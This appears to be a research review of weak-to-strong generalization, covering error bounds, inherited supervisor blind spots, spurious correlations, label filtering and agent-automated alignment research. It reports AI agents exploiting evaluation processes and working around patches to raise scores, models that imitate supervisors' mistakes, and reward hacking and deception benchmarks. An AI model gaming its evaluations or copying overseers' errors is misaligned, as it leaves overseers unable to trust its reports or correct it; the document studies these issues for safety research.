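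The guarantee covers only the average. For example, suppose the correct answer is always 0 and the student must give the same number for every input. Its supervisor answers 1 on the 90% of inputs that are common and 0 on the 10% that are rare. The student learns to answer 0.9, the average of the supervisor's answers.

| Squared error | Weak supervisor | Strong student |
|---|---|---|
| Common inputs (90%) | 1.00 | 0.81 |
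| Rare inputs (10%) | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| All inputs | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The misfit is 0.09, exactly equal to the gain. But the student is badly wrong on the rare inputs, where the supervisor made no errors.

Systematic blind spots cause a different problem. If the student can represent everything its supervisor does, including the mistakes, then its closest fit to the supervisor is an exact copy, so the misfit and the gain are both zero. This is roughly what happened in the SciQ experiment with shared features. It can happen even when all the theorem's assumptions hold. The assumption most likely to fail is that the student can represent the truth, and the second theorem measures that failure by an average too. That average might barely change if the student can't represent the truth on one input in 10,000.

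Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved a limit in the other direction in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For classification, with a different measure of distance, the student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training on weak labels minimises this disagreement, so the more closely the student fits those labels, the less room it has to improve on the supervisor.

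They found a similar bound for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor will be badly calibrated too. This matters for blind spots because people often use low confidence to decide which answers to check. A student that learned its supervisor's misplaced confidence along with its errors would not flag those errors. The bound is again an average over all inputs, so it can't show whether the confidence is misplaced on any particular slice.

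### Correcting a mistake from its neighbours

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024; a different team from the Lang and colleagues of section 1) bounds the student's error separately on the inputs the supervisor labels and on those where it abstains. It also divides the labelled inputs by their correct answer, and allows other divisions.

Their example is a crude supervisor for film reviews and similar texts. It labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. It therefore wrongly labels "an incredible waste of time" positive and correctly labels "a horrible waste of time" negative. If the student treats the two phrases as near-paraphrases, it can't copy the first label without also getting the second one wrong, which training penalises.

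The theory applies only if this happens often. Its main condition, called expansion, is that groups of wrongly labelled or unlabelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours. The student must also usually give neighbouring inputs the same answer. A student that only counts words fails this requirement, because it could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the supervisor exactly. A student that starts from a pretrained model's representation of the whole sentence is more likely to meet it, and in Lang and colleagues' experiments such a student improved on the rules.

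These bounds are more informative than a single average, but each is still an average over a large set. They don't bound the error on the wrongly labelled inputs alone. There are three ways a blind spot could remain even when the bounds hold.

First, the supervisor must be right more than half the time on each part of the division. If a developer made the blind spot a separate part, this assumption would fail, because the supervisor is wrong on most of that part.

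Second, expansion may fail. For example, a reviewer who can't recognise one type of security flaw will often mislabel a whole group of similar programs, because they tend to contain the same flaw. The student can then learn the whole cluster of errors without contradicting any correct label.

Third, the condition applies only to groups above a minimum size, and the neighbour requirement can fail on some inputs. If a student's answers to an input and to a random neighbour differ 1% of the time on average, the theory guarantees only that at least 90% of inputs have a disagreement rate of 10% or less. Rare, high-stakes inputs could all be in the remaining 10%.

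Lang and colleagues show that a finite sample is enough, in principle, to check for expansion, and they found some evidence that it holds in real data. But identifying the wrong labels requires the correct answers, which are available in an experiment but much harder to get for inputs that no person can judge.

### Errors the student filters out

*Accuracy Is Not Value* makes the distinction between inherited and corrected errors exact for a simple class of students. In this 2026 paper, Li and Cai study linear learners, such as a linear layer trained on a fixed model's features. Such a student can reproduce the part of a supervisor's error that its features can express, which Li and Cai call transmitted error. It filters out the rest. In the simplest case:

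supervisor error = transmitted error + filtered error

student error = transmitted error + floor

The floor is the error the student would still make if it were trained on correct labels. The student beats its supervisor when the supervisor error it filters out is larger than the floor.

Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce very different students. In one of the paper's examples, both supervisors have an average squared error of 5, but one student has an error of 3 and the other has an error of 6. Numbers like these arise if the floor is 2 and each supervisor's error consists of a large part of 4 and a small part of 1. A student that filters out the large part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3. A student that filters out the small part has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher than its supervisor's.

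Filtering can also do harm, because the student drops whatever it can't represent, including things the supervisor got right. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' answers and the resulting students are all identical, and only the correct answers differ. In one, the part of the first supervisor's answer that the student drops is correct, and by the paper's definitions error rises from 3.25 to 4.25. In the other, that part is wrong, and error falls from 11.25 to 8.25. Without any correct labels, no method can reliably tell these situations apart, even with unlimited unlabelled data. A limited number of correct labels can, but only if they are informative about the part in doubt, and a supervisor can't provide such labels for its own blind spots.

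All these errors are averages, so a small transmitted error could still be concentrated on one slice. The theory also suggests that better features could make inheritance worse, because a student that can represent more of the supervisor's errors can copy more of them. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes, but short training might explain the difference. Li and Cai's general results include learners that stop early, which may not have had time to pick up every error their features can express. If so, a larger student might copy more mistakes with longer training, much as the students in the OpenAI experiments learned the task first and the errors later. Full fine-tuning of a language model isn't linear, however, so this is only a suggestion.

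### Letting the student rewrite the labels

Another approach, label refinement, lets the strong model improve the labels before it trains on them. The developer shows the strong model some of the supervisor's answers as examples, asks it to answer the questions itself, and uses the new answers as training labels. The strong model can use what it already knows to correct some of the supervisor's mistakes.

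Somerstep and colleagues asked whether this is enough when the supervisor is biased. In their model, a pretrained language model contains many possible ways of answering, which they call concepts, and the weak labels are clues about which concept the developer wants. Plain training on weak labels fails because the strong model learns the supervisor's bias. With refinement, the strong model has to infer the intended concept from flawed examples, and it generally still gives some weight to the wrong concepts, so its new labels differ from the correct ones.

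With both methods, some error remains however much weak data the developer collects. This result is again about average error, and it doesn't show which inputs the remaining error affects. The paper also describes a procedure that would converge on the correct answers, but calls it idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In its test on school mathematics, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak labels, and refinement did worse than training on high-quality answers from a capable model.

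An important assumption here is that the strong model can't predict exactly how its supervisor is biased. That is reasonable for a model learning from a smaller model's answers, but it may not be for a model trained on a vast amount of human writing.

### Resisting human errors or reproducing them

A model that knows its supervisor's biases could use that knowledge to correct them or to reproduce them. Burns and colleagues take the worry that it will reproduce them from earlier theoretical work by Paul Christiano and colleagues on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check. A model trained on human judgements might learn to give its own best answer, or become a "human simulator" and predict what a person would say.

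Training can't easily separate the honest model from the simulator, because both give the same answer on every example that people label correctly. Where people are wrong, only the simulator matches the label. If people are right 95% of the time, the honest model scores 95% on the training labels and a perfect simulator scores 100%, so more training on the same labels favours the simulator.

The strong model may inherit fewer mistakes if predicting the supervisor's errors is harder than doing the task. The OpenAI results support this for small language models. Students usually learned the task before the errors, and the largest students repeated the fewest mistakes. If this also held for people supervising much more capable systems, the gap in ability would be partly helpful.

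But people may be easier for models to imitate, as section 1 explained. Putting the weak model's verdict in the prompt made imitation easy, and the average PGR fell almost to zero. Human errors are probably harder to imitate than that, but easier than the weak model's errors in the original set-up. Some are slips, which a student should average out. Others come from common misconceptions, a preference for confident writing, or an inability to follow a long technical argument, and a model that has read enough human text may predict these quite well.

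A full simulator would be easy to detect in an experiment, because its PGR would be close to zero. A partial simulator would be harder to detect, because its PGR could be high. It could give its own answer on most inputs and the human answer only where people make predictable mistakes, like the students that removed the 300-feature supervisor's random errors but kept its systematic ones.

Burns and colleagues suggest using people as weak supervisors, for example by having third-graders supervise the strongest models, or adults label questions outside their expertise. Experimenters could then compare the student with the ceiling on questions that people consistently get wrong. An experiment using only models could pretrain the student on a large amount of text generated by its supervisor and test whether larger students still copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

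## Do rare groups and unfamiliar inputs share in the average gain?

A gain in average accuracy may not extend to rare groups. Researchers usually check this by measuring worst-group accuracy. They divide the test inputs into predefined groups, score the model on each and report the lowest score. A model that gets 95% right on three groups and 60% right on a fourth has a worst-group accuracy of 60%, however small the fourth group is.

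Many tests of this kind involve a spurious correlation, in which a feature usually accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. In photographs, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier can do well by recognising grass and sand. It will then mistake a cow in a desert for a camel. Animals against their usual background form the majority group here, and those against an unusual background form the minority group.

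In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied how spurious correlations affect weak-to-strong training. The supervisor learns from labelled data containing some share of minority examples. It then labels new data for the student, where that share may differ. A developer often can't change the supervisor's training data but can choose which unlabelled data to collect.

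### When the minority shares differ

The theory in the paper concerns regression. Each input has core features, such as the animal, which determine the answer, and group features, such as whether the background is typical, which don't. Both models can represent the correct answer, but the weaker one mixes the core features with a larger set of group features, so it needs more labels to find that answer. The supervisor makes errors because it has a limited number of noisy labels, and with unlimited labels those errors would vanish. The theory therefore doesn't cover supervisor-blind inputs, where more labels of the same kind wouldn't help.

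The result is simplest when the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has unlimited unlabelled data. Apart from a common factor, the average squared errors are then:

supervisor error = k + D(t − s)²

student error = 1 + D(u − s)²

The minority group's share is s in the supervisor's labelled data, u in the student's unlabelled data, and t in the test data. D measures how far apart the two groups are, and k, which is at least 2, measures how many group features the supervisor uses.

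If u equals s, the student's error is 1 and the student always beats its supervisor. As the two shares move apart, the student's error grows with the square of the difference, and more unlabelled data can't reduce it. Roughly, the supervisor's labels are most reliable for the mix of groups it trained on. Liu and colleagues also prove that equal shares guarantee a gain when the models' representations overlap and the student has enough unlabelled data. The gain is larger when the representations are less alike.

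In the paper's example of a failure, the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's data and 10% of the student's, and the test is balanced. The student does worse than its supervisor if D is greater than 12.5(k − 1). With k = 3 and D = 50, the supervisor's error is 3.5 and the student's is 5.5. The student's error would have been 1 if the minority had made up 40% of its data too.

However, the same formulas give odd results when the test contains only one group:

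| Test data | Supervisor error | Student error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority only (t = 0) | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Minority only (t = 1) | 21.0 | 5.5 |
| Balanced (t = 0.5) | 3.5 | 5.5 |

By the paper's formulas, the student beats its supervisor on each group but loses on an even mixture of the two, which is impossible. The supervisor's error on the mixture should be 16, the average of its errors on the two groups (11 and 21). The cause seems to be a step in the proof that gives a mixed dataset the average group features of its two groups but leaves out the extra variation from mixing them. The formulas would suit data in which every input shifts a little, but they don't properly describe two distinct groups. The paper's experiments on real images are better evidence of what mismatched shares do.

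### Experiments on birds, faces and backgrounds

For these experiments, the team formed ten supervisor-student pairs from five pretrained vision models. It froze the models and trained only a classification head, the final layer that turns a model's features into an answer.

In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. In BFFHQ, a set of faces, most young people are women and most old people are men. The team built its own dataset, BG-COCO, by placing most cats indoors and most dogs outdoors. ImageNet-9 has nine kinds of object and no clearly defined worst group. Its biased version gives each object a background from another picture of the same kind of object.

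The team trained one set of supervisors on balanced data and another on data with the original bias. It then increased the minority share in the students' unlabelled data and measured how each student's gain over its supervisor changed. The table shows how many of the ten pairs had a gain that changed in the direction the theory predicts.

| Dataset | Original minority share | Balanced supervisor: average gain rose | Balanced supervisor: worst-group gain rose | Biased supervisor: average gain fell | Biased supervisor: worst-group gain fell |
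|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| BG-COCO | 5% | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0% | 7 | – | 9 | – |

Adding minority examples to the student's data almost always helped when the supervisor was balanced, but usually reduced the gain when the supervisor was biased. The supervisor stayed the same in each comparison, so a smaller gain means a less accurate student. With a biased supervisor, the added examples usually made the student worse even on its worst group, although this is normally a good way to weaken a spurious correlation.

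This is probably because the biased supervisor mislabels many minority examples. Adding more minority examples gives the student more wrong labels that follow the same pattern, and students readily copy such patterns (section 3). When the student's data had the same bias as the supervisor's, the average gain over the ten pairs was positive on all four datasets.

### Retraining on confident examples

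Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which group each example belongs to. After the usual weak-to-strong training, the developer selects the examples on which the student is most confident and retrains it on their weak labels, using a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels. If the student gives a label a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6 with ordinary cross-entropy and about 1.4 with the new function at one of the settings the team tried.

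The team tested the remedy with a balanced supervisor and biased unlabelled data, and with a biased supervisor and balanced unlabelled data. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, and all three failures involved a biased supervisor. On Waterbirds, the mean relative improvement over plain weak-to-strong training was 7.02% in average accuracy and 21.14% in worst-group accuracy. These figures were 4.32% and 3.81% on BFFHQ, and 7.50% and 7.73% on BG-COCO. On ImageNet-9, average accuracy improved by 11.73%. On Waterbirds, the remedy also improved both measures more than the confidence loss from the OpenAI experiments did.

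These are relative improvements, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 20%. Worst-group accuracy starts lower, so the same rise in percentage points is a larger relative improvement. But the worst group sometimes gained more in points too. On Waterbirds with a biased supervisor, retraining on confident examples instead of all examples added 4.8 points to average accuracy and 8.6 to worst-group accuracy.

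With a biased supervisor, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and their weak labels were nearly always correct. The remedy therefore removed most minority examples from the retraining data, yet it still improved accuracy on the worst group. This can work for birds because a waterbird looks about the same over land as over water, so the student can apply what it learned from the common cases. It would be less likely to work if the rare cases required knowledge that the student couldn't learn from the common ones.

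### How closely the two measures moved together

In these experiments, average and worst-group accuracy mostly rose and fell together. When the student had more minority examples, both usually improved if the supervisor was balanced and usually got worse if it was biased. Both also improved with the remedy. This counts against assuming that gains in average accuracy exclude the worst group.

However, "average" here means accuracy on a test set in which every group is the same size. Waterbirds over land make up 56 of the 4,795 images in the original training set, or 1.2%, but a quarter of the test set. By the slice formula in section 2, a 10-point fall in accuracy on that group would lower the balanced average by 2.5 points, but an average weighted by training-set shares by only 0.12 points. The balanced average therefore partly measures accuracy on rare groups, and should follow worst-group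 accuracy more closely than an ordinary average would.

The researchers also knew the groups in advance and had hundreds of test images for each. Even the BFFHQ minority, at one training image in 200, is far more common than a failure that might happen once in a million uses. The results are good evidence about known, moderately rare groups, but little evidence about failures that nobody has thought to define as a group.

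In an appendix, Liu and colleagues also measure fairness as the difference between the student's error on the majority and on the minority. In their theory, if the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, this difference disappears when the student's unlabelled data are balanced, even if the supervisor is biased. It also disappears as the amount of unlabelled data grows.

Equal errors can still be high, though. In the example with shares of 0.4 and 0.1, the student has an error of 5.5 on both groups, more than five times its error with matching shares. When the representations overlap, the supervisor's bias also affects the student's fairness, and the supervisor that produces the fairest student isn't always a balanced one. All these results rest on the same formulas as the main theorem, so the same caution applies to them.

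### Inputs the supervisor hasn't learned to label

A supervisor may also have to label inputs unlike any it trained on. A radiologist who knows the images from one scanner may misread those from another. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* imitates this by training the supervisor on one kind of data, having it label another, and testing the student on that second kind.

They began with AlexNet supervising DINO, a much stronger vision model. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the supervisor scored 54.9%, the student 66.8% and the ceiling 74.5%, for a PGR of about 61%. They then tested both models on versions of the photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, and the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of them.

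They also tested three datasets with more natural shifts: wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), tissue scans from new hospitals (Camelyon17) and satellite images from a different period (FMoW).

| Dataset | Weak supervisor | Strong student | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| FMoW | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

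The student fell below its supervisor only on FMoW, but the average PGR was just 1.8%. A developer who measured PGR on ordinary photographs would have had no warning of this. The ceiling model learns from correct labels for the unfamiliar images, so the results also show how much the student could have gained from better supervision.

Language tasks were less affected. With plain weak-to-strong training, students beat their supervisors in every test, including product reviews by new reviewers and medical exam questions from another country. When a supervisor trained to judge helpfulness had to judge harmlessness, PGR was 22%, close to the 23% for a supervisor trained on harmlessness. However, the helpfulness-trained supervisor's student had three times as many training examples, which may have made up for worse labels. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore eliminate the gain, but they don't always.

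The paper's own method, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how to weight them while training the student. Supervisors that differ only in their random starting points vary much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so the choice of supervisor matters more there. RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without access to the correct labels. With three supervisors, its average PGR on the natural image shifts was 16%, compared with 10% when all three were weighted equally.

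This still leaves most of the gap. RAVEN also begins by training the student on examples where all the supervisors agree, on the assumption that these labels are more reliable. If the supervisors share a blind spot, those examples will include their shared mistakes. The researchers question whether models with different random starting points are as diverse as human experts.

### Filtering out unreliable labels

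A developer could try to identify which of one supervisor's labels are wrong, rather than choose between supervisors. *Trust Functions* does this with a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activations to estimate the probability that the supervisor's answer is correct. The developer trains the network on a dataset with known answers, applies it to a new dataset, and then trains the student only on the labels the network rates most likely to be correct.

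Filtering the weak labels produced large average gains. On five multiple-choice datasets, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student averaged 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% with filtered labels and 81.2% with correct labels. On chess puzzles, where the supervisor was right 6.9% of the time, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student scored 38.1% with randomly chosen weak labels, 44.1% with filtered labels and 39.9% with correct labels.

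The researchers call the best of these results near-lossless, but they measure recovery from the student's accuracy before training, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor's accuracy. On the multiple-choice tests, the supervisor for the largest Qwen3 student scored 52.6%. The student scored 79.4% before training and 87.0% after training on correct labels. The untrained student would therefore have a PGR of 78% but a recovery of zero on the researchers' measure.

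The filter worked on new datasets in the same format as those it had learned from, but it became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Bad labels could be hardest to find on the inputs where the supervisor is also least reliable.

Filtering also changes which inputs the student sees. In chess, the filter favoured easier puzzles. To test whether this explained the filter's success, the researchers chose puzzles at random with the same mix of difficulty. This gave the 1.7-billion-parameter student most of the benefit, but the largest student reached only 35.9%, compared with 44.1% with filtering. The largest student's gain must come from something other than easier puzzles. The main results don't show whether the student improved as much on the hardest puzzles as on the rest.

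The paper also describes how to set the filter's threshold with a small labelled sample of the new data. In one test, the researchers aimed to keep the share of wrong labels below 10%, and the filter kept only 16.1% of the examples. That limit applies to all the retained labels together, so the wrong ones could still be concentrated in one topic, and a rare topic might lose all its examples. The paper warns that filtering could amplify a supervisor's biases and calls for research on whether it suppresses particular demographic or ideological viewpoints. The Waterbirds results suggest that losing rare examples doesn't always hurt rare groups, but only a test on those groups would show whether filtering had hurt them.

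### Fairness, robustness and privacy

A developer might also hope that a supervisor trained to be fair or robust would pass these properties on to the model it supervises. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested this with small Pythia models, using one with 14 million parameters to supervise one with 410 million. They compared ordinary training with adding a penalty or other safeguard to the supervisor's training alone, and with adding one to both models' training.

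To test fairness, the team had the models predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then measured the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much. With ordinary training, the student was no fairer than its supervisor. Adding the penalty to the supervisor's training made both models fairer, but the student became fairer than its supervisor only when its own training included the penalty as well. In the tests of fairness and of resistance to deliberately altered text, the safeguards lowered accuracy by no more than 1.5%.

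The student's penalty uses each person's sex directly, so some of this improvement probably came from the penalty rather than the supervisor. Pawelczyk and colleagues didn't test a penalised student with an ordinary supervisor, which would have separated the two effects. Their fairness measure also differs from worst-group accuracy. A model that predicted high incomes for 20% of men and 20% of women could appear perfectly fair even if it chose the right men but picked the women at random.

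Robustness passed from supervisor to student more easily. With ordinary training, students beat their supervisors on film reviews rewritten in unusual styles, such as Shakespearean English, and on text altered to fool a model. Adding the safeguard to the supervisor's training raised its accuracy on the altered text from 71% to 78%. The student also improved, but it no longer beat its supervisor. When both models' training included safeguards, the student beat its supervisor again, except when the supervisor had 70 million parameters.

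These results seem more encouraging than those on corrupted photographs, perhaps because the supervisor's role was different. In the photograph experiments, the supervisor had to label the unfamiliar inputs, so its mistakes on them became training data. In the robustness tests, the unusual text tested what the models had already learned, and the student could draw on its better pretraining.

The student did worse than its supervisor on privacy under all three approaches. The team trained models on emails from the energy company Enron and measured how much of the text an attacker could extract. With ordinary training, the attack recovered 18% from the supervisor and 45% from the student. Protecting only the supervisor lowered its rate to 14%, but the student's rate fell only to 44%, because the student trained on different emails without protection. Protecting both lowered the student's rate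 to 26%, still well above the supervisor's. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, and even the strong ceiling was no more private than the weak supervisor.

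## What happens when the score itself is optimised?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose a training method and then used PGR to measure how well it worked. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues instead made PGR the target in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave a team of AI agents a weak supervisor, a strong student and access to a scoring server, and left them to raise the score as high as they could.

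### From 0.23 to 0.97

The supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion. The student had to predict which of two chat responses was preferred. This is close to the reward modelling task on which Burns and colleagues' students had a PGR of only about 10%. Some test questions came from the same datasets as the training data, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The others came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, to test whether a method also worked on less familiar data.

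Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents, each running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the problem. Each agent had its own workspace for training models and could share code and findings with the others. The agents never received the correct labels, but they could send predictions to the server without limit and get a PGR back. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the best PGR was 0.97. The whole search cost about $18,000.

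The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. The agents also needed some human direction. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

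### Trying the methods elsewhere

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the leading methods to the new tasks of judging whether mathematics answers were correct and whether code worked. They could tune each method's settings but not add or remove components. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the best human-tuned method's score on code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers before any training, which were much less accurate for code.

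The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences for helpful responses. The score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

This method estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example, using clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the untrained student gives the same label. It then combines that estimate with the student's own prediction to produce a corrected label. Wen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4's base model wasn't confident enough in its predictions on the production data to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they only asked it for an immediate choice between A and B. Letting it reason first might have worked better, but they didn't test this.

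Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective one. The technical post identifies it more specifically, as a method with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. If that is right, nobody has reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had vanished in production. That conclusion is too strong, because it rests on a single trial of one method with one way of asking for the model's opinion. Still, Wen and colleagues say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

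### Higher scores without better supervision

Agents also raised the score without solving the problem. Some of their entries used accidental patterns in a dataset, and others exploited the evaluation process. Anthropic says it found and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted them, and when the team patched the environment, the agents found ways around the patches. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict.

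The test questions from unfamiliar sources should have exposed methods that relied on patterns in the data, but some of these methods also scored well on them in mathematics and code. Unfamiliar questions expose a shortcut only if they lack the pattern it relies on, and that pattern may well be in both sets of test data if the same process produced them. The team used the chat data for the main search partly because it was harder to exploit. They recommend using entirely new datasets to test any method that agents discover.

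Even a search with no exploits would exaggerate the best score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, with unlimited submissions, their test set was "essentially" a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods and so can't also use for an unbiased final score. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, each producing a student that is right on 90% of 1,000 test questions, and the supervisor's accuracy is 25 percentage points below the ceiling. Sampling noise gives each PGR a standard error of about 0.04. If the noise were independent, the highest PGR would be about 0.10 too high. Methods tested on the same questions tend to have correlated errors, which makes the effect smaller, but an agent that keeps adjusting its method in response to the scores can make it larger.

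An error of that size could change whether a student appears to have nearly reached the ceiling or to be some way short of it. But it couldn't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, and the result of 0.94 on mathematics also suggests that much of the improvement was real. PGR was a workable target for finding better training methods, at least for small models and tasks with an answer key.

### Which errors the search leaves behind

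The post reports a PGR for each method and dataset. It doesn't break the errors down by slice, or show which of the supervisor's mistakes the student corrected and which it repeated. We therefore don't know how the student with a PGR of 0.97 behaves in the worst cases.

In the worked example from section 2, a student makes 2,425 errors at a PGR of 0.23 and 575 at a PGR of 0.97. A search for the highest score has removed 1,850 errors, but the remaining 575 could still include wrong answers to all 100 high-stakes questions. If some of these are the supervisor's systematic mistakes, the search will probably remove other errors first, because students tend to keep those mistakes.

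The designs of the agents' methods suggest which errors might survive. One method, Overlap Density, had a PGR of 0.75. It scores each training example partly by how many similar examples there are and whether they have the same weak label, then trains the student on the top-scoring half. This should remove isolated mistakes, but not a cluster of matching ones like the one in section 3's security example. Having few close neighbours also lowers the scores of rare inputs.

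A method with a PGR of 0.93 first looks for a pattern in the student's internal activations that seems to separate right answers from wrong ones, without using correct labels. It gives most weight to training examples where this pattern and the supervisor agree, so mistakes they share still influence the training. The method then adjusts the student to give confident answers that don't change when the two responses swap places. A student that is confidently and consistently wrong meets this requirement just as well as one that is right.

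The method the team tried on Sonnet 4 might do better on supervisor-blind inputs. It falls back on the student's own predictions when the supervisor appears unreliable, so it could correct for a blind spot that the student doesn't share. Anthropic has released the code and datasets, so other researchers could check this by rerunning the methods and making the comparison with the ceiling described in section 3.

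*SpecBench* (2026) did measure the tail during a search, though in a different setting. It tested coding agents that repeatedly revise a program to pass a set of validation tests, and measured the reward hacking gap, which is large when a program does well on those tests but poorly in realistic use. It reported both the average of the middle half of results and the 90th percentile, which picks out severe cases. More searching didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings it made the severe cases worse. The agents were writing programs rather than training students, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason to track the tail throughout a search and not only at the end.

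### Evaluation becomes the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. If agents can easily try hundreds of methods, progress depends on measures they can optimise without overfitting.

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a broader measure. They had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents train small open models to reduce ten known failures, including deception, social bias and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of holding to the truth). They chose failures with existing benchmarks partly because *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that an automated researcher's errors may go unnoticed on tasks people can't judge well. A benchmark scores each method without human judgement,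 though people still have to decide what it measures.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the team calculated how much the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Unlike PGR, this measure counts every remaining error against the method, including errors that a model trained on correct labels would also make. The agents then optimised the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks would score about 20%, while the ordinary mean would be about 60%.

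The best methods' scores ranged from 26% on sycophancy to 96% on reward hacking. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, so its overall score of 26%, a geometric mean, implies that it closed less than 10% on the third. The geometric mean makes this weak result more visible than an ordinary mean would, but each benchmark score is itself an average, typically over about 200 test cases.

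The team also audited the trained models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. A judge model then scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for its worst moment, with 10 the most harmful. Each score is a worst-case measure within a conversation, but the reported results average the scores over many conversations. If 99 conversations scored 1 and one scored 10, the average would be 1.09.

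Chen and colleagues used these audits to check whether methods with higher benchmark scores were also safer in open-ended conversation. The table shows the average audit scores for each failure across 100 conversations per method, for four methods from different parts of the leaderboard.

| Position by benchmark score | Deception audit | Prompt injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
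| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, the winning method was no safer than the middle one, and the bottom method was worse than no training, even though its benchmark score had risen. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods on each of two failures are too few for a firm conclusion. Optimising for the benchmarks may stop helping beyond a certain point, the small models may have reached their limit, or the benefit may continue too slowly to detect here.

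Optimising a single benchmark was less dependable. One team of agents closed 71% of the gap on a prompt injection benchmark, where the model must ignore instructions hidden in the material it is processing. On three benchmarks that the agents hadn't optimised, the same method closed 69%, 2% and −12% of the gap. All ten winning methods also made the models worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed the check for lost abilities because its 200 test prompts were too few to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

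Another version of the paper, more modestly titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes all these evaluations as only proxies for how a model might misbehave in use. Anthropic also notes that some failures may be so rare or new that no benchmark exists for them. In those cases, agents that search by raising a score have nothing to optimise.

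## When is a good average enough for safety?

Whether a good average is enough depends on how much harm a single error can do and whether anyone can repair it. If a translation program gets one sentence in 100 wrong, its users lose a little time, and the developer can collect the bad sentences and retrain the program. If a program that runs a chemical plant makes one bad decision in 100, that decision may do irreparable harm before the developer can retrain the program.

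### When errors are cheap and correctable

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Only the system's average behaviour then matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The AI systems must also be unable to corrupt their training quickly or seize resources from people, because either would prevent retraining from correcting their behaviour.

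Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 customer questions a day, a wrong answer costs at most $5, and the developer retrains the assistant every night. A new product comes out, 2% of the questions are about it, and the assistant gets all of those wrong. Those errors cost at most $1,000 a day. If three nights of retraining fix the problem, the total is at most $3,000, and the developer didn't have to foresee the new product.

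Christiano's formal version compares the system with an aligned one over T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining takes account of a new example. The goal is to keep the total loss within a constant multiple of:

ρ × k × √T

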